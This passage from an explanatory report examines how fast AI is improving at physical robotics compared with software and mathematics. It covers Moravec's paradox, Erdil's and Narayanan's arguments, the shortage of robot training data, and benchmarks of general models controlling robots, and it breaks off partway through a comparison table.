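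Equal multiples don't represent equal gains in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has worked out the corresponding relationship for driving, so the fivefold difference in doubling times doesn't show that underlying progress differs by the same factor.

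Measuring AI progress by task length fails for some kinds of work. METR left out tests of video understanding because longer videos were hardly any harder for the models. Housework might have the same problem, since robots struggle to hammer in a nail, which takes a person seconds.

### Sprint times and production

Some measures of robot performance have improved very quickly. At the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres. In 2026 a robot ran it in 8.86 seconds, about 0.7 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The test was the same both times, so the results are comparable, and speed more than doubled in a year. But two races are too few to establish a trend, and continuing at the same rate would implausibly bring the winning time below one second by 2029. The 2026 games also had about four times as many robots, and a larger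 field tends to produce a faster winner.

The more serious limitation is that hardly any job consists of running. Understanding AI quotes Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, who thinks manipulation accounts for more than 90% of the value robots could provide.

Production of humanoids has grown about as fast as software horizons. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted 7,000, but included only full-size humanoids.

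| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | Mostly vacuuming floors |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | Electronics and car factories |

Humanoid production is doubling about 16 times as fast as production of robotic arms, which do far more work. Denain and Rivière describe the humanoid trend as starting from a "tiny, anomalous base". Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers of humanoids so far have not wanted them for productive work. If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but the current world supply of reducers, the gears between a robot's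 motors and its joints, is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage. The trend is better evidence of investors' and governments' confidence than of what the robots can do.

### Manipulation tests repeated over several years

The best repeated test of manipulation is RLBench, in which simulated robots do 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, after training on 100 demonstrations of each. Stanford HAI reports that the highest average success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025, so the failure rate fell by about four-fifths.

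METR's curve allows a rough comparison with other kinds of work. The odds of success rose ninefold, from about 0.9 to 1 in 2022 to 8.4 to 1 in 2025. If each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by 1.8, as in METR's software tasks, the horizon doubled about 3.7 times in three years, or once every ten months. Manipulation would then be improving faster than Tesla's driving but more slowly than software. This estimate could easily be far off. The factor of 1.8 comes from software, and METR has said it would like task-by-task results from RLBench to check whether longer tasks there are harder at all. The robot is also simulated, so the results don't reflect problems such as slippery plates or worn grippers.

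Stanford HAI reports only one year of results for more realistic housework. In the 2025 challenge based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 simulated household activities, the top team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and achieved about 26% of the required goals. The widely repeated 88% failure rate comes from the 12.4% figure. The robots and homes were simulated, although the report's summary refers to "real household tasks". The result would help measure the pace of progress if teams attempted the same tasks again under the same rules.

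The series for physical robots are even shorter. Figure's package-sorting robots went from about a quarter of a worker's speed to almost matching an intern. Galbot told Understanding AI that its newer warehouse robots take half as long per item as the one that needed 40 seconds. An analyst recalled that Unitree's G1 used to carry a light box for five minutes and then cool down for at least 30, so it worked at most about 14% of the time. By the same analyst's newer figures, it now works between 33% and 60% of the time, though this reflects a better body rather than better AI. All three improvements would matter to an employer, but each series has only two points and comes from a company or one analyst.

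The amount of training a robot needs may be falling even faster. Physical Intelligence's sock task required about eight hours of training data in late 2025. In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced a model that could do a new task after one human demonstration. But the companies chose different tasks, so comparing these figures doesn't give a rate of improvement.

Nobody seems to have tested physical robots on the same varied set of manipulation tasks for enough years to establish a trend. The existing series are too short to show whether manipulation is improving slowly or keeping pace with software.

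### Slow progress in driving as evidence about AI

Driving is the only physical skill for which METR gives a doubling time, and it was much longer than those for software and reasoning. This gives some support to the view that physical skills will improve more slowly. Driving still improved, though, and a system whose horizon doubles every 20 months makes one-eighth as many mistakes per hour after five years. METR found no kind of work in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But it warned that researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress, so the comparison might have left out skills that had stalled.

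The slow driving figure is weak evidence that AI as a whole is progressing slowly. Someone who judged the pace of AI by Tesla's software in 2025 would have expected software horizons to double every 20 months, but they were doubling about every four. Since one physical skill can improve slowly while other AI advances quickly, seeing slow progress in a physical skill again should not greatly reduce anyone's belief in fast progress.

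## Theories of why physical work is hard for machines

Robots' failures are a bad sign for the rest of AI if they come from a weakness that all AI shares, but not necessarily if they come from a difficulty specific to physical work. The main explanations for these failures also differ on whether robots could suddenly get much better.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found this out. By 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as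 well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but the best robot for moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for those tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They don't notice because, until computers, they had nothing better to compare themselves with. Seeing and walking look easy because everyone can do them.

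Moravec also saw the problem as a shortage of computing power. From the circuitry of the retina, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take 10 trillion operations a second. By that estimate, the computers of 1991 were about a million times too weak for perception and movement. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he raised the estimate to 100 trillion and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030.

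This part of the theory has not held up well. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, puts the brain at 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip used for AI. Moravec expected robots with only a billion operations a second to cook gourmet meals sometime between 2000 and 2010. Robots had that much computing power by 2004, but cooking a simple meal was still in Rivière and Denain's lowest row in 2026, so a lack of raw computing power can't be the whole explanation.

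### Erdil's revision

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, also appeals to evolution but gives it a different role. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing the strength of each one in a byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each comes to 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400, which doesn't affect the argument.) The brain therefore holds more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't specify every connection. It has room only for the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts. People have to learn the rest during their lives.

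Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by Erdil's estimate a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in that time. Large AI models have used more operations than that in training, and were trained on far more text than any person could read. Erdil argues that they would already be superhuman if they learned as efficiently as brains do. The brain must therefore have better learning methods, at least for some skills.

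Erdil expects those skills to be both old and vital, because evolution needs a long time and strong selection pressure to improve a design. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it was little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it. Reasoning evolved too recently to meet the first condition.

This would also explain why physical tasks look easy. People differ little in the abilities that natural selection has acted on most strongly. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo everyone else, so they think chess is harder than controlling their muscles. Erdil suggests using the same gap to predict automation. The further the best people are ahead of the typical person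 after equal training, the sooner AI should learn the task.

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and digital art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. If he is right, robots can keep failing while AI advances very quickly in mathematics and programming. A robot's dismissal would then be about equally likely whether or not AI is progressing fast, so it should hardly change anyone's belief in fast progress.

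Mathematics has since gone much as he predicted. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI had helped solve since September. That September, Figure's humanoid robots folded four towels in a row in only 62% of their attempts.

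But AI was already better at mathematics than at housework in 2024, so anyone who expected that to continue would have made a similar forecast without mentioning evolution. Walking is a problem for the theory too. Animals walked long before any of them had skilful hands, and walking badly could be fatal, so the theory implies that walking should be among the last skills machines learn. Yet robots now run faster than Usain Bolt but struggle to hammer a nail. Erdil could reply that hammering draws on older hand and eye skills, but the theory is hard to test if a task can count as old or new depending on how someone describes it.

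### Narayanan's criticism

Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. His target is the popular version, which says that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and the other way round. Writing in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he pointed out that nobody had ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result would depend on which tasks went into the sample, and Narayanan thinks AI researchers consider only the ones that interest them. These are his examples:

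| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices or hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts; NP-complete problems |

Researchers seldom discuss the top-left box, because programmers routinely solve such tasks, or the bottom-right box, because hardly anyone makes progress there. They are interested in soccer because people show that it can be done, and in web search because it is so useful.

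Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, 250 in each box. Half the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, so there is no pattern. But suppose researchers discuss 200 tasks from each of the two interesting boxes, where people and machines differ, and only ten from each of the others. Of the 210 tasks they discuss that are easy for people, 200, or 95%, are hard for machines, so the paradox would look to them like a general rule.

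This is a good argument against the popular version, but it is weaker against Moravec's original observation, which compared reasoning with perception and movement. His colleagues' robots took hours to pick up blocks, regardless of what else researchers chose to work on. Erdil claims only that difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI.

Narayanan's criticism also doesn't support the argument that failed robots show slow AI progress. That argument holds only if failure at physical tasks tends to accompany failure at other tasks. If the paradox is false because there is no pattern, a robot's failure still doesn't predict how well AI will do at mathematics.

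Narayanan also objects to the idea that reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for machines. Moravec was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could plan how to stack blocks but worked only in closed settings with fixed rules. Reasoning about the wider world takes common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox count among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that the limits on AI have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can quickly and accurately grade millions of a machine's legal arguments.

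### The computer vision precedent

Recognising objects used to be a standard example of the paradox. People no longer cite it, because in about 2012 and 2013 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, made AI much better at it. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but the improvement also required graphics processors, which researchers had begun to use for AI only shortly before it happened.

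Vision is a very old and vital skill, so anyone applying the evolutionary explanation in 2011 would have expected a much longer wait for a breakthrough in machine vision. Narayanan concludes that assuming robots will improve slowly is false comfort, since a breakthrough could come tomorrow. The example of vision is a good reason not to treat decades of failure as proof that a skill is out of reach. It is a weaker reason to expect a breakthrough in robotics soon, because vision researchers could use huge numbers of existing photographs, and roboticists have nothing similar.

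### How Narayanan's examples have fared

Narayanan gave NP-complete problems as one example of tasks that are hard for everyone, and said there were strong mathematical reasons to think they would be hard for AI forever. Nobody knows a fast general method for any of these problems, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. The best-known of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of on-off switches can satisfy a list of rules, each involving three switches. In 1999 computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches.

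The hypothesis turned out to be false. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found refutations on the same day, October 16, 2026, and that both companies checked the proofs by computer. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that OpenAI's method counts the solutions in subexponential time, which grows more slowly than any exponential.

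That can still be very slow. For example, if a method's running time grows as 2^√n, where n is the number of switches, going from 100 switches to 400 makes it about 1,000 times slower. The same increase would make an exponential method that takes 2^n steps 2^300 times slower, and a polynomial method that takes n^3 steps only 64 times slower. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that the P versus NP question, which asks whether 3-SAT has any polynomial method, is still open. So NP-complete problems can stay in Narayanan's bottom-right box for now, though the case for keeping them there forever is weaker.

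The research no longer belongs in that box. In January 2026, neither people nor machines could refute the hypothesis or prove Riemann's, but by late November AI had helped to do both. Narayanan had called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, which is no longer a tenable position in mathematics. He had also said the paradox would imply that AI would automate scientific research before folding clothes. If mathematics counts as science, that implication has held up better than his criticism, though only slightly, since Dyna's robots already fold towels for paying customers.

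His point about feedback has held up much better. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, which makes mathematics more like chess than law. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### The shortage of data

A rival explanation is that robots have too little data to learn from. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of robot movements he knew of contained about one year of recordings. The largest open dataset in September 2026 contained 3,500 hours, or about five months, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

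Recording movements is slow because it takes a robot, an operator and a real object. Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) reports that Google ran 13 robots for 17 months to collect 130,000 examples for one model. According to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026), 70 trainers at a state-funded centre in Wuhan work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours a day. That is less than a fifth of the hours they work. Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so their recordings may be poor examples of delicate work.

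Training robots by trial and error is also expensive. A language model can attempt a maths problem thousands of times at little cost, but Inference Magazine points out that a robot's attempts take place in the real world, where mistakes break things. Google once had a room full of robot arms practising around the clock, and later closed it.

The cost of remote-controlled recording has fallen from about $340 an hour in early 2024 to $118 in March 2026, Tech Times reports. At that price, 100,000 years of recordings would cost about $103 billion, a huge but conceivable sum. That is almost nine times the nearly $12 billion that investors put into humanoid robots in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

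Companies have also found cheaper sources of data. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings, was adding 10,000 more each week, and that data no longer limits robotics. Its next model used half a million hours, gathered from people wearing low-cost recording devices. Reaching Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years at 10,000 hours a week, but about 11 years if the weekly total doubled every year. Nobody knows whether robots need close to that much. The figure is based on how much data language models used, which may be a poor guide to how much a robot needs to learn to fold a shirt.

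The shortage probably also explains why robot models have used so little computing power. Epoch AI notes that many of the strongest ones come from laboratories that also build far larger models, so they could use more computing power if they had a good use for it. The usual estimate that robot models are trained with about 1% as much computing power as frontier models overstates the amount used for robot training, because it includes the training of the language and vision models inside them. The largest amount Epoch AI found for robot training alone was about 10^23 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of what the frontier model Grok 4 used.

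### Evidence that more data helps

Robots improve when they are trained on more data, as they should if a lack of data is the obstacle. *Motus2* (2026) reports a test of five tasks for robot hands, including screwing in a light bulb, with 20 attempts at each. All versions of the model had the same final training on the robot. The version without earlier training on first-person recordings of people failed every attempt. Adding that training raised the average success rate to 51%, and a further stage of training on robot data raised it to 84%. Figure's jump from 8% to 56% in its 30 homes also came from data on human behaviour.

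Generalist AI reports average success rates of 19% without earlier training, 64% with its first model and 99% with its second, on simple tasks such as folding boxes. The second model also had better algorithms, so the rise from 64% to 99% wasn't due to data alone.

Each further gain takes more data, however. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human video and found that each doubling reduced the error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount. If that continues, matching the improvement from 1,000 to 20,000 hours would require increasing the total to 400,000 hours. In *Zeva-Ego* (2026), 10,000 hours of human video raised the success rate on a standard test from 63.8% to 75.3%. About 2,000 hours of robot recordings did nearly as well, so an hour of robot recordings was about as useful as four or five hours of video.

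Precise work may need far more examples. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the logarithm of the number of examples needed grows linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the error a task allows and c is a limit that depends on the task. If c is 1 millimetre, and a robot needs 1,000 examples to work within 3 millimetres and 10,000 to work within 2, it would need a million to work within 1.5. The experiments covered only three tasks, but if the rule holds more widely, collecting data will improve robots' towel-folding long before it enables them to make watches.

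### Telling the explanations apart

Walking and hammering are a useful test of the two explanations, because the data explanation correctly predicts which is harder for machines, while the evolutionary explanation seems to predict the reverse.

A simulated robot can practise walking millions of times. Figure trained a virtual copy of its robot this way, and the physical robot could then walk. According to Understanding AI, the company said it had fitted years of simulated practice into a few hours. Hammering is much harder to learn this way. A robot that moves at random may never hit the nail, which leaves it no successes to learn from. Simulators also model friction and contact poorly. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot needed 50 hours of training to learn hammering from detailed hints, but only about six when it also had 25 human demonstrations.

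A comparison with children favours Erdil's explanation. A four-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience. Generalist's second model trained on half a million hours, almost 30 times as much, and the company admits that the model can't do every task reliably. If robots learned as efficiently as children, that should be plenty. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child feels what it touches and chooses what to try, while the model learned from recordings of other people's hands. Even so, data is probably scarce only relative to what today's learning methods need. Erdil accepts that enough data can make up for worse methods, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

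The gap in efficiency may be narrowing. Humanoid Guide's *GEN-1.5* describes a later Generalist model that learns new tasks from demonstrations lasting three to 12 seconds. The model needed an enormous amount of training first, but if robots could learn most household tasks from such short demonstrations, it would be hard to argue that people still have much better methods for learning a new chore.

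A third possibility is that the robots' bodies are inadequate. Inference Magazine notes that a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one of Unitree's robot hands has 94 sensors. But skilled people controlling the same robots succeed at many chores, and the robots learn from recordings of those successes.

| Main obstacle | Evidence that would support it | Prospect of sudden improvement |
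|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | Robots with far more practice than people still do worse | Possible at any time, if someone finds a better method |
| Data | Success keeps rising as data is added, and skills that simulators can teach come first | Steady gains, or a jump if good data becomes cheap |
| Bodies | Skilled operators fail with the same robot | Unlikely, because new hardware takes time to build and test |

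If data is the main obstacle, the small amount of computing power that robot models use is a reason to expect faster progress later. Companies with enough good data could train much larger robot models on computers that already exist. Epoch AI calls this unused capacity an overhang. Companies might get the data from better simulators, or use frontier models to overcome the shortage.

Working robots could also supply data. Goldberg, who co-founded the robotics company Ambi, says its package-sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years. But a robot can't gather data on the job until it is fairly useful, because nobody will use it before then. After that, more work would bring more data and better robots, so improvement could speed up after a long period in which hardly any robots were working.

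If the data explanation is right, robots' failures suggest that AI will also struggle with office tasks that leave few records to learn from and have no quick way to check the result. The test designs that METR's staff found useless may be an example. Mathematics and programming have plenty of text and automatic checks, so a robot's failure to tidy a room is a poor reason to expect slow progress in either.

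## Experiments with general AI models controlling robots

Robots' failures would be better evidence about AI in general if robots ran on the best general models and improved whenever those models did. In August 2026 Amelia Michael argued that the link between robots and the best general models is weak. Many robot models contain a vision-language model, which reads the instruction and recognises the objects in view, but it is usually small. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion. Once this component can reliably tell a cup from a bowl, a more capable one doesn't necessarily help the robot pick up the cup. Robotics companies therefore improve their robots mainly with their own data, and a new frontier model usually makes little difference to them.

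Michael also thought that above some level of capability, frontier models might control robots themselves or greatly improve the way researchers train robot models. Robots could then improve much faster than their past record suggests. In August she knew of few companies in a position to benefit directly. One was Waddle Labs, a startup that wants AI agents to write control programs for robots or use smaller robot models to control the movements.

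### Planning without hands

Whether the language component is already good enough depends on the job. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) agree in *Butter-Bench* that it is good enough for unloading a dishwasher or folding clothes, where the movements are the harder part. To test it on less predictable work, the researchers, at the AI company Andon Labs, had language models control a small wheeled robot with no arms. Built-in software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, so the models only had to decide what to do.

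In one experiment, AI models controlled a robot that had to bring someone butter. A model had to find some delivered packages, work out which one probably held butter, take it to a person who had moved from their usual place, and wait until that person had picked it up. Each model attempted six tasks five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building in advance controlled the same robot with the same tools and succeeded 95% of the time.

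No model ever both noticed that the person had moved and asked where they were. Grok 4 announced one delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 kept turning the robot for a better view of the packages until it lost its bearings and gave up. Google had trained one version of Gemini further for reasoning about physical surroundings, but it scored only 27%. With 30 attempts per model, the gap between 27% and 40% could easily be chance, but the extra training didn't produce a large improvement.

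So Michael's claim fits a robot that folds towels at a table better than one that runs errands. In 2025, even the largest models would have limited an errand robot, however good its arms were. These results are old, though, and newer models have replaced all the ones tested.

### Anthropic's tests with different bodies and controls

In *Claude plays robotics*, Anthropic researchers Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on movement as well as planning. The simplest machines were simulated devices, such as a pendulum to balance and a pinball-like game. The others were a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, a simulated arm, and a real four-legged robot.

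The models could control the robots in several ways. At the lowest level, a model set the force of each motor, one step at a time. It could also write a Python program to do this, or train a small neural network to do it by trial and error. At the highest level, it sent commands to a controller that somebody else had already trained. For example, it could set the four-legged robot's walking speed and direction, and the controller would move the legs.

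| Robot | What the model did | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Controlled the joints itself or through its own program or network | Never got up from the floor |
| Four-legged | Wrote a balancing program | Balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Four-legged | Steered a trained walking controller | 54 out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks |
| Arm | Moved the gripper directly | Completed 5.5% of attempts |
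| Arm | Supervised a trained robot model | Far better than direct control, but worse than the robot model alone |

The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is an average across the machines and tasks, including pendulums but excluding steering the walking controller, so it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could do 39% of a robot's work. The rise is more informative than the level because the researchers gave every model the same tasks and instructions. Progress was steadier with the high-level controls than with the motors.

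In the balancing tests, the researchers paused the simulation while a model worked out each command. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about one command every 12 milliseconds, but even without extra reasoning, the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one. A real humanoid would have fallen over in that time. The balancing results are therefore estimates of what the models could do if they were 200 to 400 times faster, and even with the pauses, none of them could get the humanoid off the floor. The researchers left the simulation running in the tests with an arm fixed to a table, because the arm doesn't fall over while it waits.

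The arm had to do 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, from a standard set called LIBERO. When the models moved the gripper directly, they succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts, compared with 86% for a specialised robot model. Newer models reached, touched and grasped the objects more often, but seldom finished the tasks.

Part of the difficulty was judging where things were. The researchers let the models place a cursor on the camera image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A compass reading helped every model with navigation. More time to reason made little difference to most of the models, so the failures probably weren't due to too little reasoning.

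The mistakes on the real four-legged robot were similar. No model could guide it through a full lap of the office corridors. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging towards a table it had seen reflected in a glass door, and somebody had to stop it.

A language model supervising the specialised robot model could accept, change or replace each movement that the robot model proposed. On tasks that the robot model had been trained for, every language model made the robot perform worse by overruling good suggestions. The researchers then added three tasks that the robot model had not been trained for and could not do at all, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the attempts.

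### Writing programs for robots

A model that is too slow to control a robot continuously can write a program to control it instead. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.5, using software that Anthropic had made for coding agents. In each task, Claude wrote a script to move a simulated arm, ran it, looked at what had gone wrong and rewrote it. In one case the gripper kept pushing a bowl away, and Claude worked out that the gripper should come down from directly above. The researchers didn't show Claude how to do the tasks or train it on robot data for the experiment.

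In Tsui and colleagues' tests, Claude eventually completed 84.9% of the LIBERO tasks, and 85.7% and 96% of two other standard sets of tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the same model had completed fewer than 5.5% of attempts when it moved a LIBERO arm directly. Tsui and colleagues made the tasks easier by giving Claude the exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras. They also let Claude retry, and on some groups of tasks it needed seven to ten tries on average. Together with the effect of Anthropic's cursor, the high scores suggest that Claude could often plan the movements but couldn't locate objects accurately enough in the images.

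Having exact positions didn't help Claude with fine work. It never managed to insert a peg into a hole, because it couldn't line the two up closely enough through separate commands. It was also slow, averaging 2 to 25 minutes per task depending on difficulty.

Models have had more success with the programming a robot needs before it can do anything useful. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees who were not roboticists tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, one of them with Claude's help. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave the same work to Claude Opus 4.7 with almost no human help. On the four tasks both teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took under ten. At the time of the original experiment, Opus 4.1 could not even connect to the robot without help.

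Opus 4.7 couldn't push the ball back in a controlled way, but neither could the teams' programs. Faster programming could still make robots cheaper to set up. Another system, CaP-Agent0, matched or beat human-written robot code on four of seven tasks, according to The Decoder.

In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, 15 models wrote software to make a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and compared the models' work on each with software its staff had written using coding agents. In at least one of ten simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the staff's software on four parts: locating the drone, navigating, detecting the person and following them. But it got less than halfway to that standard on the fifth, building a map of the office from video. In the real office, Fable 5 flew the drone into a wall it had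 mistaken for a doorway.

If the next model could make a good map, the drone might suddenly work, even though the other parts had been improving all along. This is the kind of threshold Michael meant.

### The case that old limits are disappearing

Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, thought that threshold might be close. In *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), published on September 7, he recalled three reasons researchers had doubted that language models could fully control robots: the models were too slow, they were bad at judging space, and they didn't understand cause and effect in the physical world. He cited Yann LeCun for the last objection. Isola wrote that these limits were "starting to melt away" with newer models such as Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

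Isola was mainly interested in how this would affect the spread of robots. Engineers now adapt a model to each type of robot, which is slow work, and usually run it on the machine itself. A general model in a data centre could control any robot with an internet connection. An improvement in that model could then reach every connected robot at once, without new hardware. Isola accepts that dedicated systems still perform far better and that delays and unreliability remain serious problems, but he suspects that these problems can be overcome.

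OpenAI had released Astra only four days earlier, so his evidence consisted mostly of Anthropic's study and a few demonstrations. In one striking demonstration, described in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The testing group Robocurve tried a simpler job, putting a block into a bowl. Astra succeeded 95% of the time, whereas Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put the block in the bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

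### Tests of models released since September

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) soon followed with a larger test of Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra chose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts (22.5%), a higher rate than any of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which had reached 19.3%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts with the same controls.

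Astra also received written task descriptions that the robot models didn't, which may have helped it. Its lead came from tasks where the robot had to understand something new. For example, it arranged number blocks to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, while the best robot model managed 4.7%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best robot model, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. On tasks requiring precision, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 20.4% for one of the other models. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on real robot arms but stopped after 33 trials because its commands were damaging the equipment.

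Success in one simulation doesn't guarantee success in another. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra was competitive with trained robot models on several sets of tasks but fell far behind them on another, RoboCasa GR1.

Real robot arms are a better test, because they sag, drift out of alignment and sometimes overheat. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a pair of them to compare nine models released between July and October. Each model had 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls or putting three objects into a safe and closing it. Models could take up to 40 actions per attempt and earned partial credit for finishing part of a task.

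The best average score doubled about every 54 days, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 60 days. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, mostly from partly finished tasks. This doubling time is only a rough guide because it is based on about three months of releases, and the score can double only once more before reaching its maximum. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the attempts, including its own. Still, some of the newer models' improvement is easy to recognise. Two of the older models closed their grippers on nothing in around 60% of grasps, while most of the stronger ones did so in about a third.

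None of these models could sensibly replace a worker yet. Astra's fastest version finished one step of a task, such as putting an object in the safe, every 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 per step. The cheapest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost only 38 cents per step but took over four minutes. If a worker paid $20 an hour needed ten seconds, the step would cost about 6 cents. The lowest cost per step among the models had fallen by a factor of 6.2 in under two months, so another fall of that size would nearly close the gap in cost, though not in speed.

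On November 25, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well nine models, including several released that month, could control a simulated G1 humanoid. A separate controller kept the robot on its feet, so the models did not face the problem that every model in Anthropic's study had failed to solve. For each of ten tasks, the models could practise five times and keep notes and code before making ten scored attempts in new rooms.

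GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. All nine models could walk the robot around packages without disturbing them. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models put a box on a shelf by squeezing it between the robot's palms, never by gripping it with the fingers.

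### How much improvement has carried over

| Models | Earlier version's score | Later version's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 46.1 | 71.0 |
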